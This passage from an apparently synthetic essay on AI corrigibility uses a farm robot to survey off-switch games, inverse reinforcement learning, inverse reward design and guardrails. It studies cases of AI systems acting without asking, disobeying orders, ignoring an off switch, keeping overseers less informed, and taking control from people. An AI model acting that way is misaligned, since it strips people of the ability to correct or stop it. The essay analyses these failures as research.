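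*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyses games in which the human and the AI share a payoff but each sees only part of the situation. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI doesn't, but it can see whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

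| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, while the user gives the same answers as before. No other policy does as well, so the best AI for a perfectly rational user sometimes acts without asking her.

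Garber and colleagues prove that if one side's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed side can make every decision. In the original off-switch game, the human is better informed. An AI that observed everything the human observes, including what she wants, would never need to ask her.

Between these extremes, two obvious remedies, giving the user more information and giving the AI less, can each make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three operating systems, the user at first sees only the first digit of her version number, and the AI asks about every piece of code. Once she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets fewer chances to say no.

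Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing anything. But if it has only a limited set of messages, adding one more message can change its best policy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores that the AI chose to defer. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the AI might do better by keeping her less informed.

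An AI that asks less in these games isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, since by definition its policy gives the human the highest expected payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may leave out things the human cares about. This matters for the specification problem because, if the payoff omits the bees, nobody has a chance to mention them when the AI sprays without asking. Garber and colleagues assume a single round, no penalty for asking and a rational human, and they don't know how often their counterintuitive cases arise in practice.

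*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot in a position much like the farm robot's. The robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this. The robot knows the probability of each outcome, and the operator knows how much she values each one. The value of the grasp is each outcome's probability times its value, summed over all the outcomes. The guardrail's formula for harm separates facts from values in the same way.

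A safe grasp is worth +430 to the operator and a dangerous one −840. She puts the chance of danger at 30%, so she estimates the grasp's value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack probably falls into the aisle. If she understood that the robot asks only about dangerous grasps, the question would lower her estimate to −840 and she would stop it.

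The operator might learn from experience instead. A dangerous grasp has a 90% chance of dropping something and a safe one never drops anything, so after one accident she would know the grasp was dangerous. The robot could also ask in the first round, knowing that she will ignore the question, so that she takes the danger into account from the second round on. On the farm, learning from the first accident would mean contaminating the well.

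Part of this failure comes from the way Tong sets up the game. The warehouse robot can only go ahead or ask, whereas the robot in the original game could also switch itself off. With that option, a robot that knew of the danger and was fairly sure the operator would mind could stop without asking.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) specifies deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. The agent has five separate utility functions in strict order of priority, covering deference to people, keeping the switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The designers therefore have to decide that deference outranks the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game, and extends the guarantee to longer interactions.

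### What the designer has supplied

The farm robot's designer never defined harm, but some of her choices are still normative inputs, because changing just one can make the robot spray where it previously asked. If the farmer errs 30% of the time, waiting is worth 9 − 14 × 0.3 = 4.8 and spraying at once is worth 4, so the robot asks.

The designer chose whose utility counts. If the farmer drinks bottled water and doesn't care about the villagers, spraying is worth +10 to him whether or not it contaminates the well. A robot that works only for him has no reason to ask before spraying, and if it asked, he would say yes. The designer could add the villagers' utility to the total, but she would have to decide how to weigh his crop against their water. The farmer would also still control the off-switch, so his answer would show only whether spraying was good for him, and Theorem 1 requires an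 answer that shows whether it was good for everyone whose utility counts. Harm to the bees matters only as much as the people she includes care about it.

The robot's prior for what spraying is worth also came from her. If she had put the chance of −50 at 5% instead of 10%, spraying at once would be worth 7 and waiting 5.9, so the robot would spray without waiting. That one number combines how likely the chemical is to reach the well with how much the farmer would mind, so a better soil survey could correct only part of it. *New paper*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Carey's reply to *The Off-Switch Game*. Carey objects that the designers may have to get an entire prior and a family of possible reward functions right for the robot to obey. He would prefer systems that shut down under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module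 works.

The designer also supplied the human model, including the farmer's error rate. If she had put that rate at 40% instead of 30%, waiting would be worth 3.4 and the robot would spray without asking. She couldn't get the error rate by counting how often he presses the switch. A farmer who never errs stops 10% of sprayings, but so does one who presses the switch at random 10% of the time. To tell them apart, she would need to know which sprayings were bad for him.

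## What must be assumed to read harm out of human behaviour?

Distinguishing the farmer's mistakes from his considered decisions requires information about his values, but the robot's main evidence of those values is his behaviour. Inferring values from behaviour is usually called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the machine learns behaviour that produces a high total. An IRL system starts with a person's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

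Most IRL methods assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *cooperative* IRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, the person and the robot share a reward function that only the person knows, so the person may act partly to teach the robot. Suppose the farmer leaves a strip beside the well unsprayed. He may have run out of pesticide if he doesn't know the robot is watching, but if he is teaching it, he probably means that it should keep away from the well. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what he would have done in other circumstances. The robot sees only a small part of that policy, so its designers have to assume the rest.

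### The usual human model

A common human model, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes better options exponentially more likely:

P(option) = exp(value of option / β) ÷ the sum of exp(value / β) over all options

This model extends the noisily rational person from the off-switch game to any number of options. An option worth β more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. As before, a larger β means a less reliable person.

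The model treats errors as random, but many real errors have causes that it leaves out. A farmer who ignores the well may not care about it, or he may care but not know that the pesticide reaches it.

Suppose the robot's probe shows that the pesticide will reach the well, and the robot watches the farmer spray twice by hand. At first it is 99% sure that he cares about the well, which would make this spraying worth −50 to him. If he doesn't care, spraying is worth +10. With β = 10, its conclusion depends on what it assumes he knows:

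| What the robot assumes the farmer knows | Chance he sprays if he doesn't care | Chance he sprays if he cares | Probability that he doesn't care, after two sprayings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pesticide will reach the well | 73% | 0.7% | 99% |
| There is a 10% chance that it will | 73% | 60% | 1.5% |

In the second row, a farmer who cares thinks spraying is worth 4 on average, so he often sprays too, and the two sprayings are weak evidence about his values. The soil, the pesticide and the farmer's behaviour are the same in both rows. Only the human model differs, and it determines whether the robot counts a contaminated well as bad for the farmer, so the human model is a normative input.

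*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists two other standard models. One assumes that people always choose the best option, and the other assumes that they seek value while keeping their choices as varied as possible. All three models are much simpler than real people, and researchers have found measurable differences between human data and data generated by such models.

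Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much the assumed model of human behaviour matters, using randomly generated decision problems and a simulated car. Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the simulated person had some other bias impaired the inference of that person's values far more than the bias itself did. Some biases even made the values easier to infer, if the robot accounted for them. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because a better one at the top is too far away to see. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal.

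### Values or mistakes?

The designers could resolve the ambiguity in the example of the two sprayings by asking the farmer what he knew. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the general problem is harder. The paper divides a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. It assumes a robot that can already correctly predict what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would give it no new information.

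Even then, any reward function at all is compatible with the behaviour. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour the robot observed. Suppose the farmer sprays every time, even after a test shows that the pesticide will reach the well. These explanations all fit:

| What he values | How he chooses | How a robot could help him |
|---|---|---|
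| The crop more than clean water | Picks the best option | Spray |
| Clean water more than the crop | Sprays out of habit | Stop the spraying |
| Clean water more than the crop | Always picks the worst option by his own standard | Stop the spraying |
| Nothing | Sprays regardless | It can't |
| Doing exactly what he does | Picks the best option | Leave him alone |

Most people would dismiss the last three rows immediately, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a Bayesian system can't do so with the usual prior, which favours simple explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that contains the farmer's values and planner can compute his behaviour with a short extra instruction, so a description of his behaviour alone can't be much longer than the simplest explanation of it. The explanation that he values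 nothing adds little to that description, so no other explanation can be much simpler.

The farmer who always picks the worst option is also easy to describe. If we take a program that describes someone maximising his reward, reverse the sign of every reward, and have him minimise instead, the new program is about as long and produces the same behaviour from exactly opposite values.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation takes a longer program, because it has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Part of their support for the conjecture is that cultures disagree about what is rational. The argument about reversed values doesn't depend on this conjecture. Both arguments depend on the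 programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation happens to be the shortest, but choosing that language would be a normative input.

People nevertheless often infer each other's wishes correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. Her call is consistent with both explanations. Examining how she reached the decision might help if it showed whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's face, but someone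 would still have to establish what the signals in her brain represent.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the assumption, shared by all these methods, that there is a true utility function to find. If some values are incommensurable, the farmer may have no rate at which he would trade his neighbours' water for his crop. An IRL system would produce a rate anyway, because its human model assumes that everyone has one.

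### Rewards that look the same on one field

Some uncertainty remains even if the human model is perfect. Suppose spraying a field has a 10% chance of contaminating the well. One farmer values spraying at +10 if the well stays clean and −50 if it doesn't. Another values it at +4 either way. Spraying is worth 4 on average to both, so the Boltzmann model predicts the same behaviour from them, and a robot that watches them on this field can't tell them apart.

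On a gravel field with an 85% chance of contamination, the average reward for spraying is 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 50 = −41 for the first farmer and still 4 for the second. A robot that had learned the second farmer's reward function while working for the first would spray on gravel. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for the standard human models this kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot uses the reward where it learned it, but that good results aren't guaranteed elsewhere. Watching the farmer on several kinds of ground would reduce the ambiguity, but it wouldn't separate his values from his mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's robot can't separate them even though it already knows what he would do on every field.

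Rewards can also differ in their timing without affecting behaviour. A *discount factor* is the weight a person gives to next year compared with this year. If the farmer's is 0.9, losing 90 this year and gaining 100 next year is worth −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0 to him. He would behave the same if moving the tool shed felt like that loss and putting it back a year later felt like that gain, so the robot can't rule this out, or even a loss of 900,000 followed by a gain of 1,000,000.

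A small error in the assumed discount factor can therefore be serious. If the real factor is 0.91, the larger pair is worth −900,000 + 910,000 = +10,000, far more than the crop or the well. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Slightly wrong assumptions about what happens after each action can have the same effect.

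These results show that such errors could occur, but not how often they would occur in practice. A learning program with any preference for small numbers would be unlikely to choose the million-point tool shed.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a negative result. They consider actions that can vary continuously, such as how much pesticide to spray. For any set of observations and any margin of error, however small, they construct a person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the human model, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

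The construction is artificial because the person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. The farmer, for example, would need a special preference for 4.37 litres that didn't extend to 4.36.

The good news requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising the reward for something has made an option less attractive to a person, raising it further can't make that option attractive again. Under this condition, Hong and colleagues prove that

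average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the human model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error in the human model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving the error in the human model then halves the limit on the error in the reward.

The researchers tested this on simulated walkers who had to cross a grid with lava to reach a goal. Walkers moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but some underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the human model from a near-perfect player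 towards these real ones, the error in the inferred reward fell, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the result.

But in each experiment the system had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. It started with the information that lava and crashes were bad. A comparable farm robot would start with the information that clean water matters and have to infer only the value of the crop.

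Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the distance between reward functions. If a farmer values clean water at +0.01 and the robot infers −0.01, the distance is tiny even though the robot has the sign wrong. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data point to a single reward function, which Skalse and Abate consider false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong, and that even a simple navigation task can violate log-concavity. They warn that relying on their bound where its conditions fail could produce catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices.

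The two sets of results are compatible. Improving the human model brings steady gains when designers have already settled most of what matters and the robot has only a few numbers to learn. A robot that must discover harms nobody listed has a much wider range of reward functions to choose from, and Hong and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect the same gains there.

### Learning the mistakes too

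Some researchers have tried to infer people's biases along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues, who used Bayesian inference to detect short-sighted planning and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person is much more impatient about a delay in the near future than about the same delay further off. This works for biases that the designers have thought of.

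A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from several similar tasks, but according to Hong and colleagues they concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. The methods that Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising add such knowledge. One starts from the assumption that people are close to noisily rational. Another trains the system on tasks where the person's goal is given, so any deviation from that goal must be a mistake. The farm's designers could pay the farmer a fixed sum for each ripe tomato and record his mistakes. They would then have to assume that he makes the same kinds of mistakes with pesticide, where nobody has told the robot what he wants.

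### When the robot has nothing left to learn

An off-switch agent defers because it is uncertain, and every answer it gets reduces its uncertainty. After enough answers, it may have no reason left to ask. This objection is called *fully updated deference*.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates this process over time. A noisily rational person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of 10 actions. Each action has 10 features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. The robot learns the weights from her orders and takes the action it estimates is best, even if she ordered another. Its actions soon have more value to her than those of a robot that obeys every order. It also obeys less and less, until it obeys only orders to take the best action.

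If the robot's model of the person is correct, its disobedience is good for her. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from the robot's disobedience.

However, a robot can become just as certain of something false. After watching two sprayings, the robot that overestimates the farmer's knowledge is 99% sure that he doesn't care about the well. It also expects him to stop 27% of the sprayings that are good for him. It now calculates that spraying at once is worth about 9.5 and asking him first only 7.2, so it sprays without asking and contaminates the well.

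*The Off-Switch Game* gives Russell part of a reply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even if a robot knew exactly what a person values, she might still know something about the world that it doesn't, such as that its plan will end in disaster, so she would still need the switch. This reply covers missing facts, provided the robot allows that it may have missed one, but it doesn't help if the robot is wrong about her values. A robot that is sure the farmer doesn't care about the well could believe everything he told it about the gravel and still spray.

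*Should Robots be Obedient?*, which Russell also co-wrote, has a more practical answer. Milli and colleagues expect any robot's model of human preferences to be wrong somewhere, and recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience for now. Designers would have to build this in, because a robot that follows its own calculation may do the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann take the objection further. If a person is not fully rational, a robot that can influence her behaviour could serve her inferred values better by taking control away from her. Their mild, present-day example is a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and infers that they must really like what they bought.

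### Missing features and faulty code

A robot can also misread an order because it can't represent the reason for it. Suppose the robot rates pesticides only by yield and price, and the farmer has three to choose from:

| Pesticide | Yield | Saving | Safe for bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | No |
| B | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| C | −1 | −1 | No |

The farmer wants to protect the bees, and so orders B. No weights on yield and saving make B better than both other options, so this robot can only interpret the order as a mistake. It will choose A if it infers that the farmer wants good yields and low prices.

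In their simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do as well as possible. Designers who are unsure whether a feature such as bees matters should therefore include it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a system that modifies itself might remove features that matter. It could discard concepts such as consent or harm because they don't improve its score, and would then treat people's corrections about them as noise.

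Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A robot that picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable will follow its first order unless no weights could make that order the best choice. So the robot obeys for a trial period of, say, ten orders, and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have refused many of them, it probably lacks a feature that matters to the person, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting damage when they weren't.

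*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass the test and still fail because it can't distinguish two actions that the person regards as different. On the farm, these could be spraying at noon, when the bees are out, and spraying after dark. During the trial, the farmer always orders the robot to spray after dark, and the robot records each order as "spray". Its model predicts every order correctly, but the robot sprays at noon once the trial ends.

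In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. A person who knows the risky action's value advises the robot. In 10% of cases the programmers got a sign wrong, so the robot treats the −50 as +54 and takes the risky action whatever she advises. The robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, and the person loses on average whatever she does.

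An off switch that the robot may ignore changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects to gain from ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This benefit disappears if the robot can reach the risky outcome by a route on which the switch doesn't work.

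The faulty robot began with the right uncertainty about whether the action was good or bad for her, but it translated the answer into a reward incorrectly and had no reason to doubt that translation. Uncertainty makes a robot defer only about the things its designers have made it uncertain about. Carey would therefore rather rely on one small, verified shutdown module.

### People who never touch the switch

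The villagers drink the water but never use the switch. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave games with a second person to future work.

The robot could watch the villagers too, but it would need a human model for them. Suppose a villager draws water from the contaminated well every morning. If she has no other source, she would do this however much she minded the pesticide, so her choice is no evidence of her values. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that she could use a clean tap nearby. With β = 10, it would expect her to choose the well half the time if she didn't mind the pesticide, but only 5% of the time if clean water were worth 30 more to her. After three mornings, the robot's odds that she doesn't mind would have risen more than a thousandfold.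 Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about a person's options can be catastrophic for reward inference.

Adding up several people's values requires another assumption, about how erratically each person chooses. The Boltzmann formula contains only value divided by β, so someone with strong preferences who chooses erratically behaves just like someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. This may not matter for one person, since Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the weights that best explain the person's orders will take the same actions even if it has β wrong.

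With two people, the assumed values of β can change whose wishes the robot follows, even though β appears to describe only how carefully people choose. Suppose the farmer's behaviour implies that spraying is worth 1 × β to him, and a villager's implies that it is worth −0.5 × β to her. If β is 10 for both, the total is 10 − 5 = +5, and the robot sprays. If the robot assumes that the villager chooses more erratically, with a β of 30, the total is 10 − 15 = −5, and it doesn't spray.

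The model can't reliably infer harm from the behaviour of everyone affected. Bees forage on sprayed flowers because they can't detect the danger, so a robot that applied the Boltzmann formula to them would wrongly infer that they like pesticide. Children who will drink from the well in twenty years haven't yet done anything that the robot could learn from.

### What the designers write down first

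An *assistance game* is a setting in which an assistant helps a person with a goal that only she knows. Most earlier experiments used small grids, about ten or fewer possible reward functions, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) increases the number of possible reward functions to about 10^400, to get closer to the variety of goals that people have when they use an assistant. It combines methods from game-playing programs with models of human behaviour.

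Even this many possibilities can leave out something a person cares about. Answers to 1,329 yes-or-no questions about what someone wants would give about 10^400 combinations. But none of those questions has to be about bees, and no amount of observed behaviour would add one that is.

Theoretical work on assistance games also starts from assumptions that somebody must write down. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's preference can change in every round, and an adversary may even choose it in response to earlier rounds. But the preference always comes from a fixed, finite list, and a fixed reward function gives the value of each pair of actions under each preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) begins with a robot that is uncertain about both the person's utility function and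 her random errors, but it assumes that the person and the robot both know the probability distributions from which these come. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, both players likewise know the probability of each goal at the start.

On the farm, the designers could base much of what they assume on surveys and experiments with real farmers, which would make the priors more accurate. The designers would still have to decide whether to include the villagers in the surveys.

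## Can a written definition be treated as evidence instead of as an order?

Writing down a reward is behaviour too, so an agent can treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. A designer usually writes with particular situations in mind. If she leaves something out, she may not care about it, or it may never have come up in those situations.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to infer the reward a designer intended from the one she wrote. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive into it. A robot that knows which terrain Alice had in mind can work out that a reward with a lava penalty would have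 produced the same behaviour on dirt and grass, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

### From the written reward to the intended one

The method applies the Boltzmann model of human choice to the choice of a reward:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(V / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is how good the robot's behaviour under the written reward would be, judged by the intended reward, in the situations the designer had in mind. As before, a larger β means a less reliable person (the paper uses β for the inverse). Dividing by the total for all the rewards she could have written gives a probability, and Bayesian inference does the rest:

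P(intended reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | intended reward) × prior of the intended reward

Suppose the farm robot's designer can write a reward for crop alone or one that also penalises dead hives. With the first, the robot sprays by day and the crop is worth 10. With the second, it sprays after dark if there are hives nearby, and the crop is worth only 8. If the designer cares about bees, a dead hive is worth −10 to her. She writes the reward for crop alone. With β = 2 and a prior of 50% that she cares, the conclusion depends on the field she had in mind:

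| Field she had in mind | Chance she writes this if she doesn't care | Chance she writes this if she cares | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hives | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hives | 73% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

On a field with hives, a designer who cares about them would get 10 − 10 = 0 from this reward and 8 from the other, so she would hardly ever choose this one. Without hives, both rewards lead to the same spraying, so her choice is not evidence of whether she cares.

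Uncertainty about the reward doesn't automatically make the robot careful. Suppose the prior probability that she cares about the bees was only 10%, and the robot moves from the field without hives to one that has them. Spraying by day is worth 10 if she doesn't care and 0 if she does, which averages 9. Spraying after dark is worth 8, so a robot that maximises the average sprays by day. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is to spray after dark.

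Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which plan has the best worst case. If the robot's starting position always counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. Of the options the researchers tested, setting zero at the average outcome in the training environment worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Choosing the reference point is a value judgment, much like choosing the default action in a definition of harm.

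### The lava experiment

The researchers tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the simpler versions, the robot's sensors could tell the kinds of terrain apart. In one of these versions, the robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one set registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target.

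In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 noisy measurements of each square. The designer's reward came from 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, but no lava. In one version, the researchers fitted the reward directly to the measurements. In the other, a program first classified each square as one of the three familiar kinds, so it always misclassified lava.

Robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning drove onto lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The version with the classifier was considerably harder for both, partly because a lava square misclassified as the target looked attractive to the robots.

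A robot can therefore avoid a danger that its designer forgot and that it has no detector for. It does this by avoiding whatever the written reward gives it no reason to trust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. They simulated the designer and left tests with real people for later.

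The robot has to know which situations the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also treats as known the rewards she could have written and the robot's behaviour under each. The candidates for the intended reward must include one close to the true reward. If the lava robot described terrain only by amounts of red, green and blue, and each candidate reward added these up with different weights, probably no candidate would match what Alice wants.

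The model of the designer's mistakes can be wrong too. If she tested the robot next to hives and forgot about them, the robot in the example would become 98% sure that she doesn't care about bees. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's work easier by letting her write a separate reward for each of several environments. The robot treats each reward as a separate observation of what she wants. The farm's designer could write one reward for a gravel field and another for a field with hives, but she would still have to think to include the hives.

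### Three readings of one rule

A guardrail can similarly treat a written rule as evidence. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that assigning probabilities to the possible interpretations of a safety rule would protect an AI from committing to a wrong one. Bengio suggests that a system could learn to translate ordinary sentences into formal variables, with a probability for each possible translation.

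In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests that people first clarify in writing what kind of harm they care about, perhaps through a democratic process or a document such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The AI would then consider every plausible reading of that definition in light of all the human culture in its data. He prefers this to labelled examples because a system could too easily fit the examples without learning what made them harmful.

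Suppose the council adopts the rule "Do not harm anyone's water or land", and the guardrail finds three readings:

| What counts as harm | Belief | Risk from spraying | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The well exceeds the legal limit | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Any detectable residue reaches the well | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| The well exceeds the limit or bees die | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.054 |

With a threshold of 0.15, a guardrail that used only the most likely reading would allow the spraying. One that used the average over all three readings, 0.204, would block it. The most cautious reading gives 0.54. In his post, Bengio favours rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. His approach would therefore block the spraying because of the risk to bees, if a belief of 0.1 is enough to make a reading plausible and dead bees are a major harm.

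The guardrail could ask the council what it meant, but it should ask about the residue and bee readings together, because it would still block the spraying if the council ruled out only one. If the council rules out only the residue reading, the other two beliefs rescale to 0.857 and 0.143, and the average is still 0.163. If it rules out only the bee reading, the average is 0.167.

The rule mentions land, but none of the three readings covers the soil. Suppose the agent proposes using pellets that stay in the ground, and the risk of harm is 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 under the three readings. Even the most cautious guardrail allows them. If the pellets have an 80% chance of killing the earthworms in a neighbour's field, and the council would have called that harm, the guardrail has applied the rule wrongly even though it uses several readings.

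Bengio calls missing hypotheses the really serious danger, because a missing hypothesis can make the system confidently wrong, while extra wrong ones only make it too cautious. Sampling more hypotheses from the same neural network won't expose the gap, because the network gives the missing ones almost no probability. He proposes a more exploratory search, and training on everything people have written, so that the system would only miss ideas that people have missed too. This should work for earthworms, which plenty of gardeners have written about, but it wouldn't help with a spring that the villagers consider sacred if none of them has written about it.

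### Learning from a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids harms without a list of possible readings of a written definition. The agent ranks its theories of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across those theories. It lets a mentor, who may be a person, choose the action instead if it estimates that the mentor could do much better, or if every plan could lead to zero reward.

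Cohen and Hutter prove a guarantee much like the later Golden Handcuffs agent's. If their agent is cautious enough, it probably won't be the first to cause any event that a computer could check for fairly easily. For the death of a hive, the proof uses a theory that matches the true one until a hive dies, then predicts zero reward forever. While all the hives are alive, both theories predict the same data, so no observation can make the disaster theory less likely relative to the true one. If the agent takes the disaster theory into account, any plan that kills a hive has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. A guardrail may never learn that hives matter if the data fit two theories of harm equally well, but here the same limitation protects the hives.

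The guarantee holds with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − share of belief covered) / prior of the disaster theory

If that theory has a prior of 0.002, covering 95% of the belief guarantees nothing, while covering 99.99% gives 1 − 0.0001/0.002 = 95%.

There is a disaster theory for harmless events too, including mowing the field, so the agent may refuse to mow until the farmer, its mentor, has mowed. His actions show the agent which events are acceptable, as a definition would. Cohen and Hutter prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes, because a person may not recognise the danger in a plan he would never have carried out himself. For example, the farmer might approve an unfamiliar pesticide that he would never have bought.

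Somebody still has to supply the rewards and choose a trustworthy mentor. The possibilities the agent considers must include the true theory of the world and the mentor's way of choosing. The intended reading of "harm" must be simple enough to check, but nobody has to know what it is. As with the guardrail, such a broad set of theories makes the calculation intractable.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that does not use Bayesian inference. In each round it either acts or asks a mentor, and it never finds out how risky an action was. It is scored on its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

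This changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if what he does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Over a long enough period, the agent can then avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that also pursue a reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both shrink towards zero.

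These agents need no definition of harm, but they need a suitable measure of similarity. If the farm agent compares fields only by soil, slope and crop, a field with a hive can look identical to one without. The agent would then copy the farmer's decision to spray by day without asking. The true reading of "harm" doesn't have to be on a list, but the agent's description of the field has to include the features that matter to that reading.

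### Putting safety above the task

Nayebi's agent asks before every action, however often it has asked before. Its five objectives, from highest to lowest priority, work as follows:

1. Deference: the agent scores +1 for waiting for a person's answer and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it scores +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
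4. Low impact: it loses points for changing how well the world meets a list of side goals, such as keeping the power on.
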